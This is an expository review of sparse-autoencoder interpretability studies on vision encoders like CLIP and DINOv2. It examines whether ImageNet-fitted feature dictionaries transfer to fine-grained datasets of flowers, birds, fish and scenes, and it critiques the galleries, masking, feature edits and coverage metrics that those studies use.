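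Many features were rarely active, weak and high in entropy, and Lim and colleagues found many of these uninterpretable. Some of them may be noise, but a feature for a detail that ImageNet hardly contains would also be rarely active on ImageNet. A few of the features that look uninterpretable there might therefore be interpretable on a dataset of warblers.

### The same features on flowers, pets and food

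Applying the dictionary to a new dataset takes no further training. Lim and colleagues ran four more datasets through the same encoder and SAE: Oxford 102 Flowers, Oxford-IIIT Pets, Food101 (photographs of dishes) and Caltech101. They collected reference images from each dataset separately. They call all four fine-grained, although Caltech101 consists mostly of everyday object categories much like ImageNet's.

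The paper's appendix follows two features across these datasets. One, a "Christmas" feature, again retrieves pictures with Christmas objects or styling in the new datasets. The other responds to hockey and skates on ImageNet. On the flower and pet datasets, its average strength was low and its top pictures had no clear connection with hockey or skates. It was stronger on Food101, where one of the retrieved pictures has a hockey game in the background and another shows a video-game character on roller skates.

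The food result is quite good evidence that this one feature is consistent, because it was active on hockey content in a dataset whose labels have nothing to do with hockey. Lim and colleagues also compared two pictures of hens in different styles and settings. A "hen" feature was active on the hen in both pictures, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one.

Their general conclusion is that a feature retrieves the same concept from another dataset if the concept exists there. If it does not, the feature is weak, its top images make no sense, or both. But nobody checked independently which concepts exist in which dataset. If the strongest flower photographs for a feature look like a jumble, the concept may be missing from the flowers, or it may be present but the feature fails to respond, for example because it depended on lighting typical of ImageNet. The pictures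 look the same in both cases. The rule can visibly fail only when a feature is strong on the new images and they clearly show something else.

All of this evidence also depends on visual judgement. Lim and colleagues give no score for how well two galleries match and no rule for choosing the Christmas and hockey features. For a second figure, they take the most representative feature for each of seven datasets and show its reference images in all seven. This rule avoids hand-picking examples, but it selects features that are active throughout a dataset, and a property that most flowers share doesn't help tell flowers apart. None of the named examples is the kind of property that separates two species.

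Looking only at the images that activate a feature most strongly adds another problem. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 photographs in the new dataset, and only 300 of them show the property it is named after. If those 300 produce the highest scores, all four reference images will show the property, just as they would if all 1,000 photographs did. A random sample of photographs at low, medium and high strengths would distinguish the two cases with little extra work.

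Comparing image sets can also show that a feature has been mislabeled. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a feature in CLIP that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2 and found one that was active on the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. The small, hand-picked set had made the "Brazil" label seem correct, and the mistake became clear only with a large, unrelated set. With birds, the check would go from ImageNet to the species photographs, but the risk of mislabeling a feature is the same.

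Even a clear and consistent gallery is limited evidence that the SAE has found the encoder's own concepts, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with partly random features score as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

### Switching features off

A feature can have a sensible gallery and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Lim and colleagues tested for this by masking features. They used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, without training a probe. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector.

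They replaced the activations after layer 11 with the SAE's reconstruction, multiplied each feature's strength by a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, and let the last layer carry on from there:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}(m \odot z) + b$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The first results on ImageNet set the scale:

| Activations after layer 11 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.25 |
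| Reconstruction with all features on | 64.82 |
| Reconstruction with all features off | 0.1 |

With all features off, every photograph yields the same activations, and accuracy falls to chance, one in a thousand. Reconstruction alone lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points, so CLIP uses some information that the dictionary does not capture. The dictionary should fit ImageNet best, so the loss could be larger on a dataset of similar-looking species. Measuring it there would be an easy first check of how well the dictionary covers that dataset.

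Lim and colleagues then asked which features matter for each class. For each class, they added up the scores $a_i[s]$ over its training photographs and ranked the features by the total. They then removed either the top $k$ features or all the others. Removing a class's top features sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the same number of random features, or of the features most active across the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large.

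Switching off random features is a weak control because few of them are active on any given patch. About 149 of 49,152 features, or 0.3%, are active on an average vector, so switching off 100 random features removes an average of 0.3 active ones from each patch. This barely changes the activation, so it should have almost no effect on accuracy. A fairer control would remove random features that are active on the same photograph with about the same strength.

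The dataset-wide features are a better control because they are active. Removing them changes the activations a lot, but CLIP still correctly classifies most of the images it classified correctly before. This fits the idea that class information sits in features typical of one class and not of the others.

The procedure appears to give each test photograph the mask of its true class. If so, keeping only the top $k$ features for, say, *foxglove* on a photograph of a foxglove also removes any evidence that it might be something else. High accuracy with a few features then doesn't show that those features could tell flowers apart when their class isn't already known. Testing that would require keeping a single set of features for all classes.

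Lim and colleagues repeated the masking on ten more datasets, including flowers and pet breeds, and accuracy again rose as they kept more of each class's top features. So the ImageNet-fitted dictionary carries information that separates flowers and breeds, subject to the caveat about labels. But the effect of masking doesn't depend on what the features are called. If the "yellow petals" feature really responds to a yellow-green background common in photographs of one species, removing it will still lower accuracy.

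### When CLIP learns the names of flowers

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is poor on some fine-grained datasets, but a small amount of training can raise accuracy a lot. Comparing the features active before and after this training is another way to test whether the existing features are enough. If the model needs new visual concepts to recognise the flowers, new features should become active. If it only needs to connect the concepts it has with the right names, the active features should stay roughly the same.

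Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP without changing any of its weights. It adds vectors to the input and first few layers of both the image and text encoders, and trains only those vectors, using a few labelled photographs per class. It trains on half of a dataset's classes (the base classes) and leaves out the other half (the novel classes). Because CLIP's weights stay the same, Lim and colleagues could use one SAE on it before and after the adaptation.

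For each class they compared the feature totals before and after. They used the 50 most active features to set the boundary for "high" and the 100 most active to set the boundary for "low". A feature that goes from low to high counts as newly important. They expressed the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain that was still possible. For the base classes of Oxford 102 Flowers, accuracy rose from 56.32% to 88.07%, so the improvement rate is

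$$\frac{88.07 - 56.32}{100 - 56.32} = \frac{31.75}{43.68} = 72.7\%$$

Adaptation removed almost three quarters of the errors. The table shows base-class results for seven of the 11 datasets, along with the average number of features per class in each group.

| Dataset | High before and after | High to low | Low to high | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Improvement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
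| Stanford Cars | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 53.45 | 56.16 | 5.8 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.72 | 31.19 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88 | 73.80 | 13.0 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.41 | 92.04 | 45.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12 | 75.17 | 47.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61 | 73.07 | 53.1 |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32 | 88.07 | 72.7 |

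Flowers had the largest improvement rate of all 11 datasets, but only about 1% of its classes gained a new top feature. Flowers has 51 base classes, so this could be a single feature in a single class. Lim and colleagues infer that adaptation mostly attaches existing concepts to the right classes.

EuroSAT is the main exception, with 4.10 new top features per class. Its satellite photographs of land use are very different from anything in ImageNet. Features for aerial pictures in general were active before and after adaptation, while features for the particular class became active only afterwards. Lim and colleagues leave open whether adaptation improved the model's perception here. The EuroSAT result shows that the method can detect a large change, so the near-zero count for flowers isn't just what the method always gives.

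Two results support their reading. In some case studies, they restricted CLIP to a couple of its top features, and the adapted model named the flower correctly where the original model, using the same features, got it wrong. After MaPLe training, accuracy on the 51 flowers left out of training fell from 69.26% to 68.41%. If the training had taught the encoder to see petals better in general, it should have helped with those flowers too.

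The explanation is also plausible because zero-shot CLIP has to connect a photograph with a name. It can fail if the text encoder poorly captures what a "globe thistle" looks like, even when the image encoder represents the plant very well. MaPLe trains the text side as well, so it can correct this. The linear probes of Van Horn and colleagues, which need no names, reached 82.0% on these flowers even with an encoder trained only on ImageNet labels.

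However, the measurement doesn't fully support this inference. The groups contain only the most active features, about 11 per class out of 49,152, and activity is measured by the number of patches, which again favours features that fill the picture. For example, a feature for the dark spots inside a foxglove might cover two patches per photograph, while features for petals, leaves and overall colour each cover 50 or more. Adaptation could switch the spot feature on in every foxglove photograph, and it would still rank too low to count as new. The measurement could therefore miss changes in rare, fine-grained features, which matter for telling similar species apart.

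The count also doesn't reflect changes in strength. A feature that rises from 0.3 to 3 on the same patches is above the 0.2 threshold both times, so its count stays the same even though its contribution to the activation has grown tenfold.

Using one fixed dictionary is a more basic limit. If adaptation made the encoder represent something that the ImageNet-fitted dictionary has no feature for, no new feature could appear in the table. The change would end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over features that mean something else. Lim and colleagues did fit a second SAE on an adapted model and got consistent masking results, but they had adapted that model on ImageNet, so those results don't show whether adapting to flowers adds new features.

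The flower result supports a narrower claim, that the broad visual features that dominate a flower photograph stay much the same while accuracy rises by 32 points. MaPLe's trainable vectors leave the weights unchanged, so the result does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change how the encoder computes its features.

### Taking the blue out of a blue jay

The masking experiments remove many features at once and measure average accuracy. Stevens and colleagues instead changed one feature in one photograph of a bird, which they compare to knocking out a gene. If a gene is active in blue birds, that suggests it causes the colour, and disabling it tests whether it does.

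They, too, fitted their dictionary on ImageNet alone. It has 24,576 features, half as many as PatchSAE, and they trained it on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of the same CLIP encoder. They also fitted a second dictionary, for DINOv2, on ImageNet. The only part they trained specifically on birds was a linear probe, which they trained on CUB-200-2011 and which correctly identified 79.9% of the validation photographs. Because CUB and ImageNet overlap, a few of these photographs may have been used to fit the dictionaries.

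An experiment begins with a photograph that the probe classifies correctly, such as one of a blue jay. The researcher selects some patches by hand, here the wing, and takes the SAE's strongest features on those patches as candidates. The reference images for one candidate show similar blue feathers on blue jays and other birds. The researcher names this feature "blue feathers", turns it down and checks the probe's new prediction.

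The edit itself differs from PatchSAE's masking in an important way. Stevens and colleagues first compute what the SAE's reconstruction misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and add it back after the edit. If only feature $j$ changes, from strength $z_j$ to $z'_j$, and $w_j$ is that feature's direction, the new activation is

$$x' = e + \hat{x}' = x + (z'_j - z_j)\,w_j$$

The edit moves the activation only along a single direction, and leaves it unchanged if the feature's strength stays the same. This avoids the 3.4-point loss that PatchSAE's reconstructions caused on ImageNet, so any change in the prediction can only come from the edit.

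Turning down "blue feathers" changed the most likely species from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a bird of similar build without the blue. The documentation for the project's code, *Module contrib.classification*, lists the probabilities behind the figure. The last column of the table shows what the probabilities would have been if the blue jay's had fallen and those of the other species had kept their proportions to one another.

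| Species | Before | After | If only the blue jay had lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clark's nutcracker | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| White-breasted nuthatch | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Florida jay | 0.07 | not listed | 0.12 |

The nutcracker was already in second place, so any edit that lowered the blue jay's probability enough would have put it first. Its move to first place is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents blueness. The Florida jay is also blue, and its probability should have risen to about 0.12 if the edit had affected only the blue jay. The last two places in the list after the edit are the great grey shrike at 0.11 and the blue jay at 0.10. If these lists show the four most likely species, the Florida jay ended at 0.10 or less. In that case, both blue species became less likely relative to the grey ones, which is what one would expect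 from a feature for blue feathers but not from one for blue jays. The effect is small and comes from one photograph, but it does help distinguish between these two explanations.

Stevens and colleagues give three more examples with birds. Turning down the "yellow feathers" feature changes the probe's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and turning down "red feathers" changes it from purple finch to field sparrow. Another feature responds to patterns like the black necklace of a Canada warbler. Without that feature, the probe predicts a Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

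These examples show that an ImageNet-fitted dictionary has some features that matter for telling birds apart, but three of the four involve a large area of colour. Blue, yellow and red things are common in ImageNet, so an SAE gains a lot by learning features for them. The necklace is closer to what a field guide would mention, but it doesn't show that the method would work for the rust-coloured patches on a Siberian jay. Stevens and colleagues also picked the birds, patches and features by hand, so we can't tell how often the method fails. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers can steer only 10 to 15% of CLIP's neurons and SAE features.

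### What an edit can prove

A gallery of reference images, however large, shows only that a feature and a visual property occur together in some photographs. The property may play no part in the classification. If editing the feature's direction in the activations changes the prediction for a photograph, that prediction depends on the direction, because nothing else was changed.

But an edit does not establish what the direction means, since the blue jay's probabilities would be the same if the researcher had called the feature "jay wing" or "North American garden". The name is supported only by the pattern of gains and losses across species, preferably one predicted beforehand. If the feature stands for blue feathers, turning it down should also make "indigo bunting" less likely on a photograph of one, but should not affect the result for a cardinal. Turning it up on a nutcracker should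 make "blue jay" more likely. A plotting tool in the same code, *Module contrib.classification.plot_logits*, is suited to such tests. It varies three features one at a time, at strengths from −10 to 10, and plots the scores of three classes for each. Results at negative strengths need some caution, since an SAE's feature strengths never fall below zero on a real photograph.

An example from the project's documentation shows how an edit can work for the wrong reason. With a photograph of a sunflower, turning up a feature that responds to pagodas and similar buildings makes "lotus" the most likely class, and then turning up one for potted plants changes it to "bonsai". The classifier has evidently learned to associate pagodas with lotuses, so turning up the pagoda feature can change the prediction as readily as turning up a petal feature would, even though a pagoda is not part of the flower.

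Turning down individual features can help test whether a probe for species photographs relies on background clues, which its accuracy alone can't rule out. For example, turning down a snow feature should reduce the accuracy of a probe that recognises Siberian jays by the snow around them, but not of one that relies on plumage. Stevens and colleagues did something similar with DINOv2 and a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. When they turned down a "sand" feature everywhere in the picture, the classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels of the other patches hardly changed.

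A highlighted wing in a reference image does not prove that the feature depends on the wing, because the layers of a vision transformer mix information between patches. By layer 11, a vector at the wing's position may contain information from the head or the background. Han (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, warns that the place where a feature is active can therefore mislead people about what caused the activation. The paper's method, CaFE, looks for the patches that cause it. In tests that inserted patches into images, the patches CaFE chose were better at restoring or suppressing a feature than the patches where the feature was most active.

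To show that a model uses blue feathers to recognise a blue jay, we need evidence that the feathers in the photograph activate the feature and that the feature changes the prediction. The edits by Stevens and colleagues test only whether the feature changes the prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) did both kinds of test on a network trained to recognise aircraft models, blurring parts of the image as well as suppressing features. Some of the features responded to several unrelated things, and they located aircraft parts only coarsely. Sharma's SAE learned from aircraft photographs, so the result is not direct evidence about ImageNet-fitted features, but the same pair of tests would work on birds. Someone could recolour the blue jay's wing grey in the photograph and check whether the "blue feathers" feature weakens and the prediction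 moves the same way as it did under the edit to the feature.

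## Comparing features with expert labels of body parts, attributes and taxonomy

In the gallery and editing experiments, a researcher looks at a few images, picks a feature and chooses a name for it. Labelled datasets allow a stricter test, because other people have already decided which patches show a fin or which birds have a white throat. The researcher checks whether each label has a matching feature in the dictionary. Counting the labels without a match is the closest anyone has come to measuring coverage directly.

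### Finding one feature for each label

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a simple version of this test. (The lead author is the same as for the blue-jay edits, but the study and the encoder are different.) For every label and every feature, they train a logistic probe whose only input is the strength of that one feature. Let $z_{n,i}$ be the strength of feature $i$ on patch $n$, and let $y_n$ be 1 if the patch has the label and 0 if it doesn't. The probe's estimate is $\sigma(w z_{n,i} + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The label's feature is the one with the lowest average loss on the training images:

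$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \Big[-y_n\log\sigma(wz_{n,i}+b)-(1-y_n)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_{n,i}+b)\big)\Big]$$

Pairing each of the 16,384 features with each of the 151 labels takes about 2.5 million tiny classifiers. Stevens and colleagues then score the chosen features on validation images, which had no influence on the choice. Otherwise the scores would be too high, because some features match a label by coincidence. If one in a thousand does, a dictionary of this size has about 16 of them.

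One of their scores, probe $R$, is the share of a no-input probe's loss that the feature removes. For a label on 10% of patches, the best such a probe can do is predict 10% for every patch, which gives a loss of 0.325. A feature that lowers the loss to 0.195 has an $R$ of 0.40.

Average precision is easier to picture. It ranks all patches by the probe's estimate, goes down the list, and notes at each patch that has the label what share of the patches so far have it. The average of those shares is the score:

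$$AP = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{r\,:\,y_r=1}\frac{\text{labelled patches among the top } r}{r}$$

where $P$ is the number of patches with the label. Suppose there are ten patches, four of which show a dorsal fin, and a feature ranks the fins 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th. Then

$$AP = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{4}{8}\right) = 0.81$$

Purity at $k$ is the share of a feature's $k$ strongest patches that have the same label. In the example, three of the four strongest patches share a label, so purity at 4 is 0.75. Stevens and colleagues use $k = 16$. Coverage at a threshold is the share of labels whose chosen feature has an average precision at or above that threshold. If the dorsal fin's feature scores 0.81, the eye's 0.35 and the barbel's 0.12, coverage at 0.3 is two out of three.

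Stevens and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3, which is fairly lenient. A feature reaches it by ranking 30% of the fins above all patches without fins and the rest near the bottom, or if only three in ten patches are correct throughout the ranking. How lenient the threshold is depends on how common the label is, because a random ranking of many patches scores about the label's share of all patches. A score of 0.3 is far better than chance for a label on 1% of patches, but hardly better for a label on 25%.

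### ImageNet features on photographs of rooms and streets

Stevens and colleagues fitted their dictionaries on 100 million patch activations from the last layer of DINOv3 ViT-L/16, computed on ImageNet photographs. They then tested the dictionaries on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes in which people have outlined objects of 150 classes. The scoring uses 151 classes, presumably because unlabelled areas form a class of their own. They did not use ADE20K's images or labels to fit the dictionaries, so this tests transfer from ImageNet, although not to a fine-grained dataset.

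They compared two kinds of SAE with two older methods, also fitted on ImageNet. K-means sorts the patches into 16,384 clusters, so each patch has a single active "feature", its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The last column of the table gives coverage as a number of classes.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features per patch | Purity at 16 | Mean AP | Coverage at 0.3 | Classes covered, of 151 |
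|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.619 | 1 | 0.795 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 4 |
| PCA | 0.352 | 256 | 0.612 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 12 |
| Plain SAE | 0.460 | 64.1 | 0.748 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 63 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.702 | 6.5 | 0.808 | 0.319 | 0.450 | 68 |

The SAEs clearly do better than the older methods, but part of their lead over k-means comes from matching each label to only one feature. With 16,384 clusters and 151 classes, k-means has over a hundred clusters per class on average, so a cluster can contain only sky and still cover just a small part of all the sky. This fits the high purity and very low coverage of k-means. It can't explain the whole gap, since the best cluster for "person" was active on roads.

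The difference between the two SAEs is small. Stevens and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE has 7.9% higher coverage, but this is a relative gain ($0.450/0.417 = 1.079$). The absolute gain is 3.3 percentage points, or five classes, and the plain SAE has the higher probe $R$ (0.425 against 0.402). Reconstruction error is a poor guide to either metric. PCA has the lowest error in the table and covers 12 classes, while the Matryoshka SAE has the highest and covers 68.

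Even with the best dictionary, 83 of the 151 classes have no feature above a lenient threshold. ImageNet may be the cause, since a dictionary fitted on photographs of single objects could easily lack features for parts of a room. But the encoder may also represent these classes poorly, or the dictionary may spread each class over several features, none of which passes the threshold alone. Stevens and colleagues do not report a probe on the full activations, which would show whether the encoder is the problem, or a second dictionary fitted on ADE20K, which would show how much the choice of fitting images matters.

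Coverage depends heavily on the encoder. With the same fitting images and number of features, it was 0.245 for the small DINOv3 model, 0.430 for the medium one and 0.450 for the large one. Within the large model, it rose from 0.079 at layer 14 to 0.450 at layer 24, the last. Someone who tested only layer 14 might have concluded that ImageNet features hardly transfer to scenes.

The test also doesn't measure consistency, because it uses ADE20K's labels to choose each feature. If the best feature for "toilet" responds to white tiles on ImageNet, the test still counts the class as covered. To test consistency, a researcher would use ImageNet's labels to choose the feature, write down its name, and only then score it on the new images. This would work for any class that the two datasets share.

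### Fish anatomy from a dictionary fitted on fish

Stevens and colleagues ran the same test on FishVista with ten labelled body parts, including the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. The Matryoshka SAE did much better here than on scenes:

| Test images | Images used to fit the dictionary | Probe $R$ | Mean AP | Purity at 16 | Coverage at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | ImageNet | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.808 | 0.45 |
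| FishVista | 56,300 fish images | 0.440 | 0.610 | 0.931 | 0.90 |

The second column matters for interpreting the fish result, because the SAE used for FishVista was newly fitted on 56,300 fish images and tested on 4,600 others that have outlines of body parts. The dictionary is therefore target-fitted, and its coverage of nine out of ten parts is no evidence that ImageNet concepts transfer to fish. This is easy to miss because the same paper describes its ImageNet-fitted dictionaries at length and calls the fish experiment the same procedure.

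The result shows that DINOv3's activations encode fish anatomy in a form that an SAE can separate without any labels. So if a dictionary fitted on ImageNet had no feature for the dorsal fin, the encoder would not be the cause. Stevens and colleagues do not report how their ImageNet-fitted dictionary scores on the same 4,600 images, although this would be a natural comparison.

The rise from 0.45 to 0.90 doesn't measure the benefit of fitting on the target images either. FishVista has ten labels and ADE20K has 151. Many of ADE20K's classes are objects that appear in few scenes, whereas nearly every fish has a head and an eye. Stevens and colleagues also point out that the fish images are more alike than the scenes, which they think makes the activations easier to reconstruct.

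Body parts that cover more patches had higher average precision. This fits with the SAE's loss, which favours common properties. But part of the pattern would appear even if all the features were equally good, because the chance level of average precision also rises with a label's share of patches. Small parts are at a further disadvantage because each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a patch that contains an eye probably contains some of the head as well.

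Stevens and colleagues conclude that work on rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or better algorithms. Rarity should be an even bigger problem for a dictionary fitted on ImageNet, which has so few fish. Finding the dorsal fin is also only a first step towards telling species apart, because two related species usually both have one. They may differ in the fin's height or number of spines, which FishVista's outlines don't label.

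### Birds with white throats

CUB-200-2011 labels each photograph with 312 attributes, which comes closer to what a field guide describes. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used these attributes to examine features of CLIP. Their main aim was to improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by strengthening the features already active on an image. As part of this, they looked for features where the images that activate them most strongly share an attribute, which they call "concept coverage". This measure is closer to purity than to coverage, because it describes a single feature and doesn't count how many attributes have a matching feature.

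They fitted the SAE on unlabelled training photographs from CUB itself, so this too is a target-fitted dictionary. It has 3,072 features for CLIP's whole-image vector. They describe two of them in detail:

| Feature | What its strongest images share | Active on (share of the class's photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| 511 | Grey upper parts, white underparts | Western gull 97%, California gull 90%, mallard 77%, least tern 77%, horned puffin 53% |
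| 3067 | White throat, black eyes | Ringed kingfisher 60%, white-breasted kingfisher 40%, belted kingfisher 30%, scissor-tailed flycatcher 23% |

Feature 511 is active on almost no warblers, buntings or hummingbirds. Chatzoudis and colleagues think it represents gull-like birds, and that feature 3067 represents an attribute that unrelated species share.

Both readings are plausible, but other explanations fit the numbers about as well. Gulls, terns, mallards and puffins all live around water, and people often photograph them on it or against open sky. A whole-image feature has no location, so nobody can tell from these figures whether feature 511 responds to grey backs or to the sea. Four of the top five classes for feature 3067 are kingfishers, so it looks more taxonomic than its description suggests. It is also active on 13% of the pelagic cormorants, which are almost entirely black.

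An attribute shared by a feature's top images reveals little about the feature if most images in the dataset have that attribute. For example, most birds have dark eyes. If 80% of all photographs carried the label "black eyes", ten randomly chosen photographs would all have it with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.11$, and in a dictionary of 3,072 features that would happen by chance over 300 times. A better score would compare an attribute's frequency among the top images with its frequency in the whole dataset.

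Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report how many of the 312 attributes have a matching feature, and they explicitly don't claim human interpretability. Their examples show that a dictionary fitted to bird images may contain such features, but not how many, let alone how many one fitted to ImageNet would contain.

Another of their experiments is more informative about general dictionaries because it used a single SAE fitted on the combined training images of CUB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The last two contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet but 1.93 on CUB, which is worse than replacing every bird with the average bird. Strengthening the active features raised CLIP's accuracy on CUB from 51.8% to 52.7% with the bird-fitted SAE but lowered it to 48.8% with the shared one.

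CUB supplied only about 4% of the shared SAE's training images. The SAE may well have learned what distinguishes birds from lorries, since that matters for the whole collection, but it lost the much smaller differences among birds, against which the error on CUB is measured. The images in this mixture are mostly tiny, so the error figure doesn't apply to an SAE fitted on full-size ImageNet photographs. It does show that including the target images isn't enough if they are a small minority.

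### When a label needs several features

A dictionary can represent an attribute completely and still fail the one-feature test. Suppose it has four features for dorsal fins, one each for tall, low, spiny and folded fins. If each is active on a different quarter of the fins and on nothing else, each has an average precision only slightly above 0.25, and "dorsal fin" counts as missing. Predicting a dorsal fin whenever any of the four is active would score 1. Larger dictionaries are more likely to split a concept in this way, so a larger dictionary could score lower than a smaller one even though it represents more.

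Klotz and Dantas (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match a group of features to each label. Their method turns both features and labels into yes-or-no values and searches for a combination of features that reproduces the label. It consistently did better than matching one feature to one label. Some of the 83 ADE20K classes that Stevens and colleagues found were not covered may therefore be spread across several features. However, there are many more groups of features than single features, so more of them will fit a label by accident, which makes it even more important to check matches on held-out images.

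Klotz and Dantas also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. The bird version, synCUB, could answer the question about gulls and water. A feature that represents a grey back should weaken when the back changes colour and stay the same when other attributes change. Their score measures whether the matched features respond in the expected direction and only to the intended attribute. They found that dictionaries of moderate size were the most interpretable, possibly because small dictionaries merge attributes and very large ones split them.

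Attributes can rarely be compared in isolation in real photographs, because they tend to occur together. A feature that responds to cardinals will also predict a red belly, a crest and a thick bill. Stevens and colleagues define coverage so that one feature can count for several labels. On a bird dataset, a few species detectors could therefore cover many attributes without representing any of them separately. Comparing birds within a species, such as males with females, would separate some of these attributes.

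### Features and the tree of life

Taxonomy also provides expert labels for every species photograph, and these can be used to measure how specific a feature is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) take the 16 images on which a feature is strongest and look up the species in each. They then find the lowest common ancestor for each pair of images, which is the smallest group in the taxonomy that contains both species. Its depth is 1 for a kingdom, 2 for a phylum, 3 for a class, 4 for an order and 5 for a family. The feature's depth is the average over all 120 pairs.

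They fitted most of their dictionaries on ImageNet, but they fitted the one for this experiment on iNaturalist. It is a Matryoshka SAE with 1,536 features for CLIP activations. Its five nested levels are sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. If the levels followed the taxonomy, taxonomic depth should rise steadily from each level to the next.

| Level in the dictionary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
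|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of its features | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with level, and therefore that the SAE's hierarchy can match the human one. The evidence for this is thin. Average depth falls between the first two levels and barely changes between the third and fourth, and level 0 contains only three features, so its average could easily have been different.

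About 43% of the species in iNat2021 are plants, so roughly half of all random pairs of species belong to different kingdoms and have no common ancestor on this scale. The average depths of 3 to 4 are well above what random pairs would give, so the features follow taxonomy to some extent. They mostly follow it at the level of classes and orders, far above species, which is unsurprising with 1,536 features for 10,000 species. An ImageNet-fitted dictionary that finds only broad groups on iNaturalist may therefore be no worse than one fitted on iNaturalist itself.

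Average depth can be misleading. If eight of a feature's top 16 images show one species, the other eight show a species from a different order of the same class, and two pictures of the same species count as depth 7, then 56 pairs have depth 7 and 64 have depth 3, for an average of 4.9. The feature would look like one for a family, although its images come from two orders. The measure also penalises features for attributes. A feature for blue feathers is active on jays and buntings, which are in different families, and a feature for blue in general would also be active on butterflies. Low depth would make the blue-feathers feature look vague, even though a birdwatcher would find it more useful than a feature for an order.

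Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ImageNet-fitted dictionaries on ImageNet itself. They fitted an SAE with 12,288 features on each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and compared the features with the WordNet hierarchy. If a feature is active on a set of classes $C$, and $h$ is the smallest WordNet category that contains them all, its "ontological coverage" is

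$$\frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$. One feature in layer 24 was active on seven bird species and scored 0.119, which is 7 out of ImageNet's 59 bird classes. In layer 36, there were 90 features that were active on more than one class and scored a perfect 1. Some of these stood for whales, for warships, and for elasmobranchs (sharks and rays).

So ImageNet-fitted dictionaries do contain some features for whole groups of organisms. Ninety is less than 1% of the dictionary, but the measure is severe on large groups. If a feature is active on all 59 bird classes and one kind of aeroplane, $h$ becomes a category that includes most physical objects, and the score collapses. Small groups have it much easier, since the whales in ImageNet are just the grey whale and the killer whale. (The paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better,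 but its results show the opposite. The early layers' whole-image vector held almost no information about the class.)

The shark-and-ray feature would make a good test of transfer because ImageNet has only a few species of each. If the feature represents the whole group, it should be active on sharks and rays that ImageNet lacks and inactive on bony fish of a similar shape. Olson and colleagues used only ImageNet, so their study doesn't show whether the feature transfers.

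### How far the features form a hierarchy

An SAE with one feature for jays and another for blue jays can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving the jay feature off whenever the bird is a blue jay, though a biologist would expect that feature to be active on every blue jay. Researchers call this effect absorption. Suppose that "jay" adds an amount $a$ along one direction in the activations and the blue jay's special markings add $b$ along a perpendicular direction. With a feature for each, the sparsity penalty is $\lambda(a+b)$. A single "blue jay" feature that points along the combined direction reconstructs these activations just as well, with a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. If $a = b = 1$, the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$.

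On new data, this could make a feature miss part of the category it appears to represent. Most of ImageNet's jays are blue jays, so a dictionary fitted to ImageNet is likely to have a separate feature for them. A feature that looks like a general jay feature might then be active only on other jays. Scored against the label "jay", it would miss the most common species, even though the images that activate it most strongly would look convincing.

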